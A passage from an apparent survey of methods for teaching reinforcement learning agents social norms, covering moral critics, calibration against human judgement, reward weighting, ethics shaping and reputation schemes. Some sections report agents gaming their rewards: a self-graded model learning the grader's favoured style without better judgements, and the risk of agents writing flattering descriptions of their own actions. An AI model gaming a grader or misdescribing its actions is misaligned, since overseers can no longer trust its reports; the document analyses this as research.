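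The labels served only to measure behaviour. A separate classifier, trained on short everyday scenarios that people had judged right or wrong, guided the agent. The classifier's input was the word "I" followed by the action, with nothing about the situation.

The agent itself learned action values. The value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted a penalty whenever the classifier's score *f* was above a threshold τ:

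Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ if f(a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

Here γ is the size of the penalty, not a discount factor. They set it to 10, enough to amount to a ban.

The threshold is meant to keep the agent from acting on noise in the critic's scores. Suppose the delivery robot is choosing a route, and the critic scores the short route 0.8, the paved route 0.3 and the gravel route 0.05. The paved and gravel routes are both harmless, and the difference between their scores is noise.

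| Route | Value | Critic's score | Value with a threshold of 0.5 | Value minus 10 × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 0.8 | −4 | −2 |
| Paved | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gravel | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the threshold, the robot takes the paving. Without it, meaningless variation in the scores sends the robot along the gravel.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same weakness in the games. They also tested a simpler alternative that subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each action the classifier flagged. They then repeated both methods with the true labels in place of the classifier. In the table, immorality is the total severity of harm to others per episode, and completion is the share of the available points the agent earned.

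| Method | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, raw score taken off action values | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier, penalty on rewards | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, thresholded penalty on action values | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True labels, penalty on rewards | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True labels, penalty on action values | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The thresholded penalty cut immorality by 39% and barely reduced the agent's points. The researchers also give a figure of 64%, which is roughly how much higher the unguided agent's immorality was than the guided agent's. When the true labels replaced the classifier's, nearly all the harm disappeared, so most of the harm left under the classifier came from its mistakes. The classifier was only 63.4% accurate on a hard test of everyday moral judgements.

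A penalty on action values applies before the agent acts, so the agent can avoid a bad action it has never tried, whereas a penalty on rewards works only after the agent has taken the action at least once. But a penalty on rewards can account for an action's consequences, which are sometimes the only reason the action is wrong. The penalty of 0.5 may also have been too small compared with the points the agent could earn.

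All these agents earned less than 4% of the points, so they explored little of the games. The expert walkthroughs, which earned every point, had an immorality score of 14.12. The experiment shows that a critic can remove needless harm from weak agents' play. It provides little evidence about strong agents, which would often have to steal or use violence to earn more points.

### Making the critic affordable

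Hendrycks and colleagues ran each method for up to 15,000 training steps from each of 125 starting points, or up to almost two million steps in total. Each step had several possible actions to judge. Judging them all is feasible with a small classifier but very expensive with a large language model.

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, moved the large model's work to before the agent's training. Their critic was a version of Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. They used it once, to score a collection of recorded moves from other games. A model about a hundredth of the size then learned to suggest moves from this collection, and each example counted in proportion to

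1 − P(bad)

where P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the move is wrong. A move with a P(bad) of 0.9 had a weight of 0.1, and one with a P(bad) of 0.05 had a weight of 0.95. The small model therefore learned to suggest few harmful moves, and the agent chose among its suggestions with only the game's points as a reward.

In the same 25 games, this agent's harm score was 1.26, against 1.48 for Hendrycks and colleagues' method, and it earned 3.76% of the points instead of 3.39%. The reported 25% reduction is in harm per point earned. When the researchers also added a norm penalty to the reward, the agent earned only 2.45% of the points and its harm score rose to 1.53. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising two objectives at once. However, the penalty came from a smaller critic, whose errors may have contributed.

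The drawback is that the critic's mistakes limit the agent's options. If Delphi wrongly flags an action, the agent will rarely be able to try it, and lowering a threshold later won't make it available again.

### More games and rarer offences

MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) is a collection of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions. It covers more than 572,000 scenarios. Its labels mark 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing, and show when an agent gains power or makes other characters worse off.

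Pan and colleagues gave one of their agents an "artificial conscience", a penalty on action values like the one in Jiminy Cricket but with separate scores for immorality, power and harm to others' welfare. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) later trained agents of this kind on ten of the games in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. Violations are scored relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

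| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to pursue goals | 12.84 | 103.58 |
| Llama 2 7B, also told to act ethically | 12.39 | 96.98 |

The conscience removed about a third of the violations and reduced the agent's points by about 7%. The ethical instruction had less effect on Llama 2, a small language model from 2023. Llama 2 committed few violations, but this means little because it scored barely more points than random play.

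Mujtaba and colleagues also trained new critics, one for each kind of violation, and used them to adjust the action probabilities of agents that had already been trained. On average, the critics detected 89.6% of violations, and their overall accuracy was 88.8%. Critics with similar figures can still raise many false alarms when violations are rare. For acts such as killing or trespassing, the labelled data contained about 100 examples and nearly 20,000 counterexamples. With those numbers, a critic that detected 90% of trespasses and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless actions would flag about 90 trespasses and 2,200 harmless actions, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. If every flagged action were banned, the agent would lose about one in nine of its harmless options.

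With a higher threshold, the critic would raise fewer false alarms but miss more trespasses. If it then detected 60% of trespasses and flagged 1% of harmless actions, 23% of its alarms would be correct. The better threshold depends on how bad a trespass is compared with a pointless detour, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### Whose judgement counts as correct?

Calibrating a critic means making its scores match people's judgements, so that about 80% of people object to the actions it scores at 0.8. Designers can only do this if they know how much people agree with one another.

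Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked whether Jiminy Cricket's moral labels matched people's judgments of events in context. The original annotators had labelled events in the source code without regard to circumstances, so they always labelled breaking into a house as bad. The researchers showed crowd workers 210 of these events, each with the 15 preceding turns of play, and five people judged each event. The workers considered 81% of the events morally relevant. They agreed with the original label of good or bad 67% of the time, but with the full label, which included severity and who was affected, only 24% of the time.

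Two workers agreed on whether something was good or bad 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30. Together, these figures imply that random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 76% of the time. A critic trained on majority verdicts gives a firm answer even where people are divided.

Language models tend to make the problem worse. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues contrast people's marked uncertainty over moral dilemmas with the overconfidence that earlier studies found in language models. A critic might score the robot's trip across the gravel at 0.95 when only 55% of people object. If it gives the same score to actions that everyone objects to, no single threshold can separate the two cases. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues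 developed ways to measure how likely a model is to make each choice, how uncertain it is and how consistently it answers. They applied these to a large survey that included 680 scenarios with no obvious right answer.

Senthilkumar et al. (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Calibration to Human Responses in Ethical Ambiguity via Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models and brought their probabilities closer to people's answers. BERT and RoBERTa, which are older and much smaller classifiers, still fitted those answers better, so a bigger model isn't necessarily the better choice for a norm critic.

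Even a critic that matches people's verdicts perfectly might not be good enough. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that testing for matching verdicts may fail to assess the moral reasoning a model needs in real use. A critic could give the accepted answers to familiar cases for reasons that don't apply on a busy street.

### Asking GPT-3.5 for a number

The critics described so far were trained specifically for moral judgement. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) tested whether a general-purpose chatbot could supply the norm reward directly. The agent had to find a key and reach a door on a 10-by-10 grid. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, rated the consequence of touching each object from −10 to 10.

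The agent also used the rating to explore cautiously. A broken vase was rated −3, so the agent avoided stepping towards a vase 30% of the time. After training, it never touched the vase, whereas an agent without the norm reward broke it 215 times in 300 test episodes.

Another grid contained a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes. The agent used only the hamburger when the prompt described a public place, and all three when it described a private one. Wang takes this as evidence that the model understands context, and the ratings did change sensibly. But the result also shows a flaw in the reward, which encourages actions that are merely acceptable. The agent's task was to reach the door, and it showered and ate only because GPT-3.5 had rated these activities above zero. A designer can avoid this by giving harmless actions a norm reward of zero, however highly the critic rates them.

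Wang compared GPT-3.5's ratings of five events with those of 15 people. The ratings were similar except for eating in public, which GPT-3.5 treated as eating in a restaurant, while some of the people thought of public transport. With so few people and events, the comparison can reveal obvious errors but can't calibrate the ratings.

### Several moral theories from one model

A critic's verdict also depends on which moral theory it applies. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge each action from five standpoints: consequences, duties, virtue, care and social justice. Each standpoint produces probabilities for which action is best. The method gives less weight to a standpoint that conflicts with the others, then combines the probabilities using Dempster's rule, a way of pooling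 evidence from several sources.

In the simplest case, Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a robot can go up or right and all five standpoints give 0.6 to going up. The combined probability is

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88

Five mild preferences have combined into a strong one. This would be reasonable if the five sources were independent, but they all come from the same model, so combining them also amplifies any error they share. Reducing the weight of a dissenting standpoint is also debatable, because a single theory's objection may point to a real problem.

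Dubey and colleagues first trained agents on the task alone, then trained them further with the combined probability as a norm reward. In this second stage, they replaced the task reward with a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and original policies.

In the first of two toy worlds, a robot had to fetch milk from the far corner of an 8-by-8 room, comforting crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. The method worked well, but a handwritten reward of +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one worked better. GPT-4o-mini sometimes stated that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then recommended going right because the milk was in that direction, even though going up would have been just as quick. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better, so this failure may be rare in current models.

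The second world was a five-lane road where the car could rescue trapped grandmothers by driving through their positions. A handwritten reward produced many rescues but also many collisions and lane changes. An agent trained on simulated human feedback rescued about ten grandmothers and had about four collisions. The agent trained with GPT-4o-mini's judgements rescued more and neglected its driving less than the agent with the handwritten reward, but it still had more collisions than the original. Writing a reward by hand was easy when there were two kinds of baby to count and much harder when several goals competed, so a critic is more likely to be useful in the second case, despite its errors.

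### Training language models with model graders

Developers also use model judgements to train language models themselves. Mujtaba and colleagues mention two such methods: constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace people's. When the model being trained also has a task to complete, the reward combines the judging model's score with success at the task. *MoralReason* (2025) uses a broadly similar composite reward, with one part for reaching the decision that follows from a given moral theory and another for reasoning according to that theory.

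In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The same model graded the arguments against written criteria covering 15 aspects of a good argument, and its score was the only reward.

For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If the preferred answer changed when the order did, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical model converted the results into a strength score for each answer. Training then made an answer more likely if its score, after a deduction for excessive length, was above the average of the other seven. A Kullback–Leibler penalty kept the model close to its starting point, much as in Dubey and colleagues' method.

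The researchers checked the grader against people's ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. It gave contradictory verdicts or declared a tie on 33.5% of pairs. On the rest, it chose the argument that people preferred 78.5% of the time, ranging from 55% when people were nearly indifferent to 93% when they strongly preferred one. This is thorough calibration by the field's standards, but it tested the quality of the arguments, not whether their conclusions were right.

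That gap turned out to matter:

| Test on new material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgments did not improve. Its answers contained more "must" and "should" and fewer concessions, the style the grader rewarded. Without any training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced verdict changes to 2.1%.

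The training would have looked successful to anyone who monitored only consistency. The result comes from one small model that graded itself, so a larger, separate grader might do better. In the same comparison with people, a 31-billion-parameter version left only 10.7% of pairs undecided, but it was hardly more accurate on the pairs it decided, at 80.4%.

### Harmless steps, harmful journeys

Most of these critics judge one action at a time, so they can miss norms about patterns of behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot's route home happens to match that of a woman walking alone at night. The robot saves energy by staying two metres behind her, because people step aside for her and leave a clear path. For 40 steps, it stops and turns wherever she does.

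At every step, the description is "I move one cell along the pavement", and the critic scores it 0.02, so no threshold above 0.02 will flag any step. Adding up the scores doesn't help, because an ordinary delivery of 40 steps has the same total, 0.8. The critic can't distinguish the two trips, although anyone who watched the whole journey would say that the robot had followed her home.

A critic that receives a summary of the whole trajectory can object, but its judgement arrives late. If it imposes a penalty of 5 at the end and the discount factor is 0.95 per step, the penalty is worth only

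5 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64

at the moment when the robot could most easily have taken another street. The agent also has to work out which of its 40 moves caused the problem.

Designers could instead add some history to each description, such as "I have been behind this woman for 20 steps, and I move one more cell", so that the penalty comes sooner. But the reward then depends on the past, so the agent's state has to include the same history for the problem to remain a Markov decision process. The designers also have to guess in advance which history will matter, which is much like having to know the norm already.

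In one case from Wang's experiments, one path to the door required breaking ten vases, and the other required killing a person. GPT-3.5 judged each step separately, rating a broken vase at −3 and a death at −10, so the vases added up to −30 and the lethal path scored better. Such errors are likely because the scale stops at −10, so four broken vases are enough to outweigh a death.

When Wang asked GPT-3.5 to compare the two outcomes, each as a whole, it chose the one in which the vases were lost. The agent therefore stored its trajectories and, after every ten episodes, had the model choose between two of them. The agent then slightly raised the value of every action in the chosen trajectory. By the end of the experiment, it had stopped taking the lethal path.

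But a comparison only identifies the better of two trajectories, which may still be bad, and here the update made breaking vases more attractive to the agent. Wang's summaries also listed only the objects the agent had touched, so a similar list would omit the woman on the pavement.

Judging whole trajectories takes fewer model calls than judging each step, since a 40-step trip needs one call instead of 40. But whole trips rarely repeat exactly, so storing the answers for reuse saves less. A sensible arrangement would use a lightweight step critic to block obvious violations and a more capable model to review a sample of complete trips.

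### What the description leaves out

The main advantage of a norm critic is that it can judge acts no demonstrator performed, and designers can apply it to a new task without recording new demonstrations. Hendrycks and colleagues' annotators needed six months to label 25 games by hand, while their classifier was trained on everyday scenarios, with no data from the games.

However, the norms it covers are those of particular people. *Goofus & Gallant* reflects what Western adults expected of children when the strips appeared, and Al Nahian and colleagues warn against treating its norms as universal. Ammanabrolu and colleagues similarly warn that Delphi's training data, the games and their own crowd workers' labels all lean heavily towards Western norms. Comparing such a critic with labels from the same population won't reveal this bias.

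Missing context is a more immediate problem for a robot. "I take the parcel from the doorstep" could describe either a collection or a theft, and Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier would have given both the same score because it received only the action. A fuller description can help a lot. In the *NormAct* experiments, naming the relevant objects and people improved compliance far more than supplying a list of norms.

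Writing that fuller description is difficult because it requires deciding what is relevant. In Wang's grid, the critic rated the phrase "breaking a vase", which Wang had already attached to the object. On a real street, a vision system would have to detect the vase, predict that it will fall and put this into words before the critic could flag the action. If the system outputs "I move forward" instead, the critic will rate the action as acceptable, which is correct for the sentence it received.

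Letting an agent describe its own actions adds a further risk, because training may then reward flattering descriptions over better behaviour. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model took a step in this direction when it learned the style its grader scored highly. It is safer to take the descriptions from sensors or logs that the agent can't edit, and to have people check some of them against recordings of what the robot did.

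## Adding the norm reward to the task reward

Whether a norm reward comes from demonstrations, corrections or a norm critic, the agent has to pursue it alongside the task reward. The most common way to do this is to add the two. If *w* is the trade-off weight on the norm and the task gets the remaining 1 − *w*, the agent's reward at each step is

(1 − w) × task reward + w × norm reward

Adding the norm reward to the task reward gives a single number, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises this advantage.

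For the delivery robot, the short route has a return of (6, −4) and the paved route (3, 0). Their totals are

short: 6(1 − w) − 4w = 6 − 10w

paved: 3(1 − w) = 3 − 3w

The robot always drives through the flowers when *w* is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and always takes the paved route when *w* is above it. There is no intermediate behaviour, and the Pac-Man agents in the next section changed their behaviour just as suddenly.

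### The weight depends on the units

A learned norm reward has no natural scale. Suppose another norm model gives the same rewards multiplied by ten, so that the penalty for each flower-bed cell is 20 instead of 2. The short route's total becomes 6 − 46w, and the threshold falls to 3/43, or about 0.07.

| Norm weight *w* | Paved | Short, 2 per cell | Short, 20 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
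| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2 | −12.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −17 |

Both robots have learned the same norm, but with a weight of 0.1, the first tramples the flowers and the second goes around them. A designer therefore cannot tell from the weight how much a norm will influence an agent's behavior without also knowing the scale of both rewards.

Normalization puts the objectives on a common scale. One method rescales each objective so that, among the policies worth considering, the worst scores 0 and the best scores 1. The short route then scores (1, 0) and the paved route (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.5 whatever units the norm model used.

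But recalculating the scale for every street discards information about how bad each violation is. A short route across 20 flower-bed cells would also become (1, 0), so at a weight of 0.45 the robot would cross 20 cells as readily as two. It is better to choose one divisor from a representative set of streets and use it for every street. The robot will then accept a longer detour to avoid a larger bed.

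Normalization makes weights comparable but doesn't show which one is right. MORAL infers the weight from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. Without such comparisons, a designer usually trains an agent at each of several weights and compares the results. Evenly spaced weights can be misleading. With the second norm model and steps of 0.1, the robot crosses at a weight of 0 and goes round at every other weight, so the designer can't see how close the decision is. Multiplying the ratio w/(1 − w) by a constant factor at each step, as in 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, covers a wide range of scales with few agents. The designer can then add weights between any two neighbours that produce different behaviour.

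For each agent in the sweep, the designer needs the task return and a count of actual violations. The norm return can't replace that count because it doesn't penalize violations that the norm model misses, whatever the weight. At a weight of 1, the task reward no longer counts, so the robot has no reason to prefer the paving to the needlessly long gravel route.

### Compromises that no weight selects

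No weight makes the fourth route optimal, which crosses one flower-bed cell and has a return of (4, −2). On a graph of task return against norm return, this route lies below the straight line between the short and paved routes, so at any weight at least one of those two has a higher weighted sum.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the problem in a standard test environment where the agent is a submarine looking for treasure. The agent wants both a large treasure and a short trip, but the more valuable treasures are farther away. There are ten Pareto-optimal trade-offs, and the front they form is concave along its whole length. A sweep of 11 weights found only two of them, the nearest treasure and the farthest.

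Theorists seem to disagree about how serious this is, and the difference is whether the agent may choose at random. *gTLO* (2022) treats linear methods as incomplete because they can't find policies in the dents. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that in discounted problems the achievable returns form a shape without dents, so for every point on the front, some weight recovers it. A robot that tosses a fair coin between the short and paved routes averages (4.5, −2), which beats the fourth route's (4, −2) and fills in the dent. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but can miss some if they may not.

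Even then, the weight can't select the compromise the designer wants. If the robot crosses the bed with probability *p*, its return is (3 + 3p, −4p). At a weight of 3/7, the total is 1.71 for every value of *p*, so the algorithm might return any of these policies. At any other weight, the best *p* is 0 or 1. A designer who wants the robot to cross on 25% of trips can get this with a budget for violations, as described earlier, but not with a weight. Crossing at random may also be the wrong compromise, since residents who would accept one trampled cell on every trip may still object to two on half of the trips.

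*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarization. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible return on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and minimises the largest result. The best possible returns for the robot are 6 and 0:

| Route | Task shortfall | Norm shortfall | Largest, with both weights at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
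| Short | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Paved | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The fourth route now scores highest among the fixed routes. If the robot may choose at random between the short and paved routes, each norm weight determines a single mixture of the two, and a weight of about 0.69 gives the 25% crossing rate.

In practice the formula is harder to use, because the largest shortfall over a whole trip is not a sum of step-by-step rewards. Shah and Jeewa found that the formula recovered only three of the ten treasures. In a second world with three objectives, it found fewer good trade-offs than the weighted sum, though they were more varied. Neither method got more than 14 distinct solutions from 64 settings of the weights. Pareto Q-learning, which has no weights and keeps every undominated option in a table as it learns, found nine of the ten treasures, but its table was too large for the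 second world.

### Bonuses and penalties from what most people do

The weighted sum adds the norm reward at every step. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) introduced ethics shaping, which adds a norm reward only when the agent differs from people on something they nearly always or almost never do. The people need not be doing the agent's task. Wu and Lin prefer recordings of people with many different goals because they assume that whatever these people all do is probably ethical.

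The first step is to combine the recordings into a human policy. In each state, the method counts how often people took each action. It assumes that one action is right and that each recorded choice identifies it with confidence *C*, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is then

(C / (1 − C))^(difference in their counts) = 19^(difference in their counts)

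This formula treats the recordings as votes. If 51 of 100 people go round a flower bed and 49 cross it, the difference is 2, and the human policy goes round with a probability of 361/362, or 99.7%. Because the formula makes a nearly even split look almost unanimous, the method is safest for norms that hardly anyone disputes, which are the ones Wu and Lin have in mind.

The agent's learned action values give it a probability for each action too, and the method compares the two policies:

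- If the agent is more likely than people to take an action, and people's probability is below a low threshold, the agent gets a penalty for taking it.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take an action, and people's probability is above a high threshold, the agent gets a bonus for taking it.
- Otherwise the task reward stays as it is.

The size of the bonus or penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in that state, multiplied by a constant. Bonuses and penalties have separate constants, which serve as trade-off weights. With a constant of 1, if the human policy crosses the bed 0.3% of the time, a robot that crosses it half the time loses 2.25 per crossing. The penalty falls to 0.27 when the robot crosses 10% of the time, and to zero once it crosses no more often than people do. Bonuses also shrink as the agent's policy approaches the human one, which should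 make it harder for the agent to keep collecting them instead of doing its task.

Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulated scenarios, using programs that followed ethical rules in place of people. In the first, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. It earned 20 for the milk and lost 1 for every other step. The room also contained 16 babies, five of them crying, who did not affect the task reward. The simulated people comforted a crying baby next to them with a probability of 95%, and avoided stepping on the other babies with the same probability.

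The robot with ethics shaping stepped on fewer babies and comforted more of them than an ordinary agent, and learned the task about as quickly. It even comforted more babies than the simulated people, who wandered at random and helped whichever baby they met, while the robot could plan a route past several.

In the second scenario, a car had to avoid other cars, and injured cats sometimes lay in its lane. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats it hit without noticeably changing its task reward or its collisions with other cars. The third scenario replaced the cats with elderly people stranded in traffic, whom the car rescued by driving to them. The shaped agent rescued many more of them but earned a slightly lower task reward. Rescue is harder because the car can avoid a cat in several ways but can reach a given person by only one lane.

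Wu and Lin tuned both constants, along with the learning rate and discount factor, and reported the best performance, so their results show that suitable constants exist, but not that a designer could find them easily. The method also compares policies state by state, so the agent gets no guidance in a state where nobody has been recorded, because the human policy there is uniform.

### Learning from who gets punished

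People also reveal norms by how they react to others, as when drivers honk at someone who cuts in. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces agents that learn from such reactions. Each agent can fire a beam at another agent nearby. Firing counts as disapproval, and passing up a chance to fire counts as approval. Every agent can see a record of all these events.

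Each agent trains a classifier on the record to predict, from the scene just before an event, whether the group would disapprove. The classifier then adds an extra reward to the agent's own:

- +α if the agent punishes someone and the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more
- −β if the agent punishes someone and the classifier puts it below 0.5
- 0 if the agent doesn't punish anyone

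An agent complies with the norm because the others punish it when it doesn't. It gets no reward for compliance itself. A first hit freezes the agent for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes it for another 25 steps. The learned reward shapes how agents enforce the norm, and their enforcement changes how much reward different behaviors earn in the original task.

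Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games that reward cooperation. In the first, half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Berries grow faster when most of them are the same colour, but replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the second, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up before apples will grow. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other, so the gain came from punishing different behaviour.

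The size of the extra reward also matters. In the main experiments, β was twice α. When the researchers set both to 0.9, an agent could gain by wrongly hitting a rival if this won it an apple. The group's return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary agents. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves also did somewhat worse.

A more serious problem was that the group's return rose early and then collapsed when the classifier kept learning throughout. One likely reason is that successful punishment removes the bad behaviour, along with the examples that taught the classifier to recognise it. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. This kept the norm stable, but a delivery robot with a frozen classifier would miss later changes in what people accept.

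The classifier also learns whatever the group happens to punish. Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred, because chance patterns in early punishment reinforced themselves. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that the same process could establish harmful or unfair norms. Because all the punishers were other learning agents, the experiments show how a norm can form among machines, but not how well a classifier would learn an existing norm from people's honks and complaints.

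### A reputation that scales the task reward

Instead of adding a norm reward, a designer can make the task reward depend on good behaviour. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, give the agent a reputation between 0 and 1 and scale its task reward accordingly. Their method uses two sets of norms. Written rules cover safety and the law, and a model trained on recorded behaviour covers unwritten social norms. At each step:

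1. The agent chooses an action. If the written rules forbid it, the system carries out the nearest permitted action instead.
2. The system measures the distance *d* between the chosen action and the nearest one that each set of norms allows. Compliance is (τ − d)/τ, or 0 if *d* is larger than the tolerance τ. The lower of the two compliance scores is δ.
3. The agent's reputation *w* rises by α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, but it can't exceed δ. A serious violation therefore takes it straight to 0.
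4. The system multiplies a positive task reward by the new reputation. It multiplies a negative one by 2 minus the reputation, so that a loss can double.

Here *w* is the reputation, not a trade-off weight, and α sets the speed of forgiveness. Reputation recovers slowly at first and then quickly. With α at 10, the reputation of an agent that behaves well after a serious violation rises from 0 to 0.001, 0.012, 0.134 and then 1, so the agent is fully forgiven after 4 steps. With α at 0.1, forgiveness takes 45 steps. The agent can observe its own reputation, so the problem remains a Markov decision process even though rewards depend on past behaviour.

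Varys and colleagues illustrate the method on a grid with a lawn. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.99, and the social norm is to keep off the grass. The most direct route has two steps on the lawn followed by four off it, the last of which reaches the goal. With α at 10, the agent regains its full reputation exactly as it arrives:

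−2 − 2(0.99) − 2(0.99)² − 1.99(0.99)³ − 1.87(0.99)⁴ + 100(0.99)⁵ ≈ 85

(The published figure is 86.) With α at 5, its reputation on arrival is only 0.26:

−2 − 2(0.99) − 2(0.99)² − 1.99(0.99)³ − 1.96(0.99)⁴ + 26(0.99)⁵ ≈ 15

Varys and colleagues compare this route with one that offends less and one that avoids the lawn completely:

| α | Steps to full forgiveness | Direct route | Less offending route | Route round the lawn |
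|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

Crossing the lawn is the best choice when forgiveness is fast and the worst when it is slow. The return for going round stays the same because an agent that goes round keeps its full reputation. The designer can therefore lower α to slow forgiveness, and stop once going round gives the highest return.

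Going round is the best of the three routes in the table when α is 1.2 or less. Varys and colleagues conclude that it is always optimal in this world at those values, but they overlook that an agent can also wait for forgiveness. An agent could take the direct route, step back and forth on permitted squares after leaving the lawn, and reach the goal on its twelfth step instead of its sixth, by which time its reputation would be back to 1. With α at 1.2, the same formulas give it a return of about 70, compared with 67 for going round. If forgiveness were slower still, waiting would reduce the return too much to be worthwhile, but a designer who checked only the obvious routes would stop lowering α too soon.

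Multiplying the two rewards avoids the weighted sum's problem with units. Doubling every task reward doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. However, the norm then matters only while the agent has task reward to gain or lose.

The main experiment used a traffic simulator. A car had to cross a busy junction from west to east and give way to a vehicle from the north, and its task reward favoured speed. The written rules covered safe driving and a speed limit of 50 km/h. The learned model predicted the normal range of speeds at each moment, with a tolerance of 1 km/h. Its training data came from simulated drivers, although the researchers call them human.

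| Driver | Time steps to cross |
|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 |
| HAVA, forgiveness in 45 steps | 225 |
| HAVA, forgiveness in 4 or 15 steps | about 200 |
| Written rules only | 150 |
| Learned norms only | about 160 |

With only the written rules, the car accelerated aggressively to avoid waiting. With only the learned norms, it accelerated normally but drove through the junction without giving way. With the full method and slow forgiveness, it waited its turn, and its speed differed from the simulated drivers' by 0.8 km/h on average. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

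That test is weaker evidence than it sounds, since failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The simulated drivers also used the same driving model as the written rules, which probably made the two sets of norms easier to reconcile than they would be with real drivers. The researchers switched off the simulator's safety checks only for the car that had just the learned norms. That car drove dangerously with only the reputation penalty to deter it, so much of the full method's safety comes from step 1, which overrides forbidden actions whatever the agent has learned.

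### Norm terms written by hand

Evidence from real people enters the 2026 study of pedestrians and vehicles, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, but in a limited way. The researchers recorded 3,456 games in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, and both wanted to cross first without a collision. They compared successful games with unsuccessful ones and wrote three extra reward terms by hand, based on the differences:

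- a penalty when the outcome stays uncertain for too long
- a penalty when the two sides' attitudes don't complement each other, for example when both push ahead or both hang back
- a reward for raising the two players' combined expected score

The weights came from a grid search. The agent did not learn the norms itself, but some parts of the reward came from data. A neural network trained on the human games predicts who will cross first or whether the two will collide, and the first and third terms depend on its predictions. The threshold for too much uncertainty also comes from the human games.

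By the end of training, the predicted probability of a collision was about 0.05 for the agent with the norm terms and 0.15 for the agent with only the task reward. In a tournament of ten policies, with 1,000 games per pair, the agent with the norm terms had the highest average score and the highest combined score with its opponents. The task-only agent also scored fairly well, but mostly by reducing its opponents' scores.

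The norm terms may not account for all of the improvement, because the grid search also changed the weights on the task terms that both agents shared. For the agent with the norm terms, it doubled the penalty on predicted collisions from 0.015 to 0.030 and cut the reward for moving forward from 0.035 to 0.025. Either change would make an agent more cautious even without a social norm. A fairer comparison would include a third agent with the new task weights and no norm terms. All the tournament opponents were programs, some trained to imitate people, so these results don't show how pedestrians would respond to either reinforcement learning agent.

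## Switching between a task policy and a norm policy

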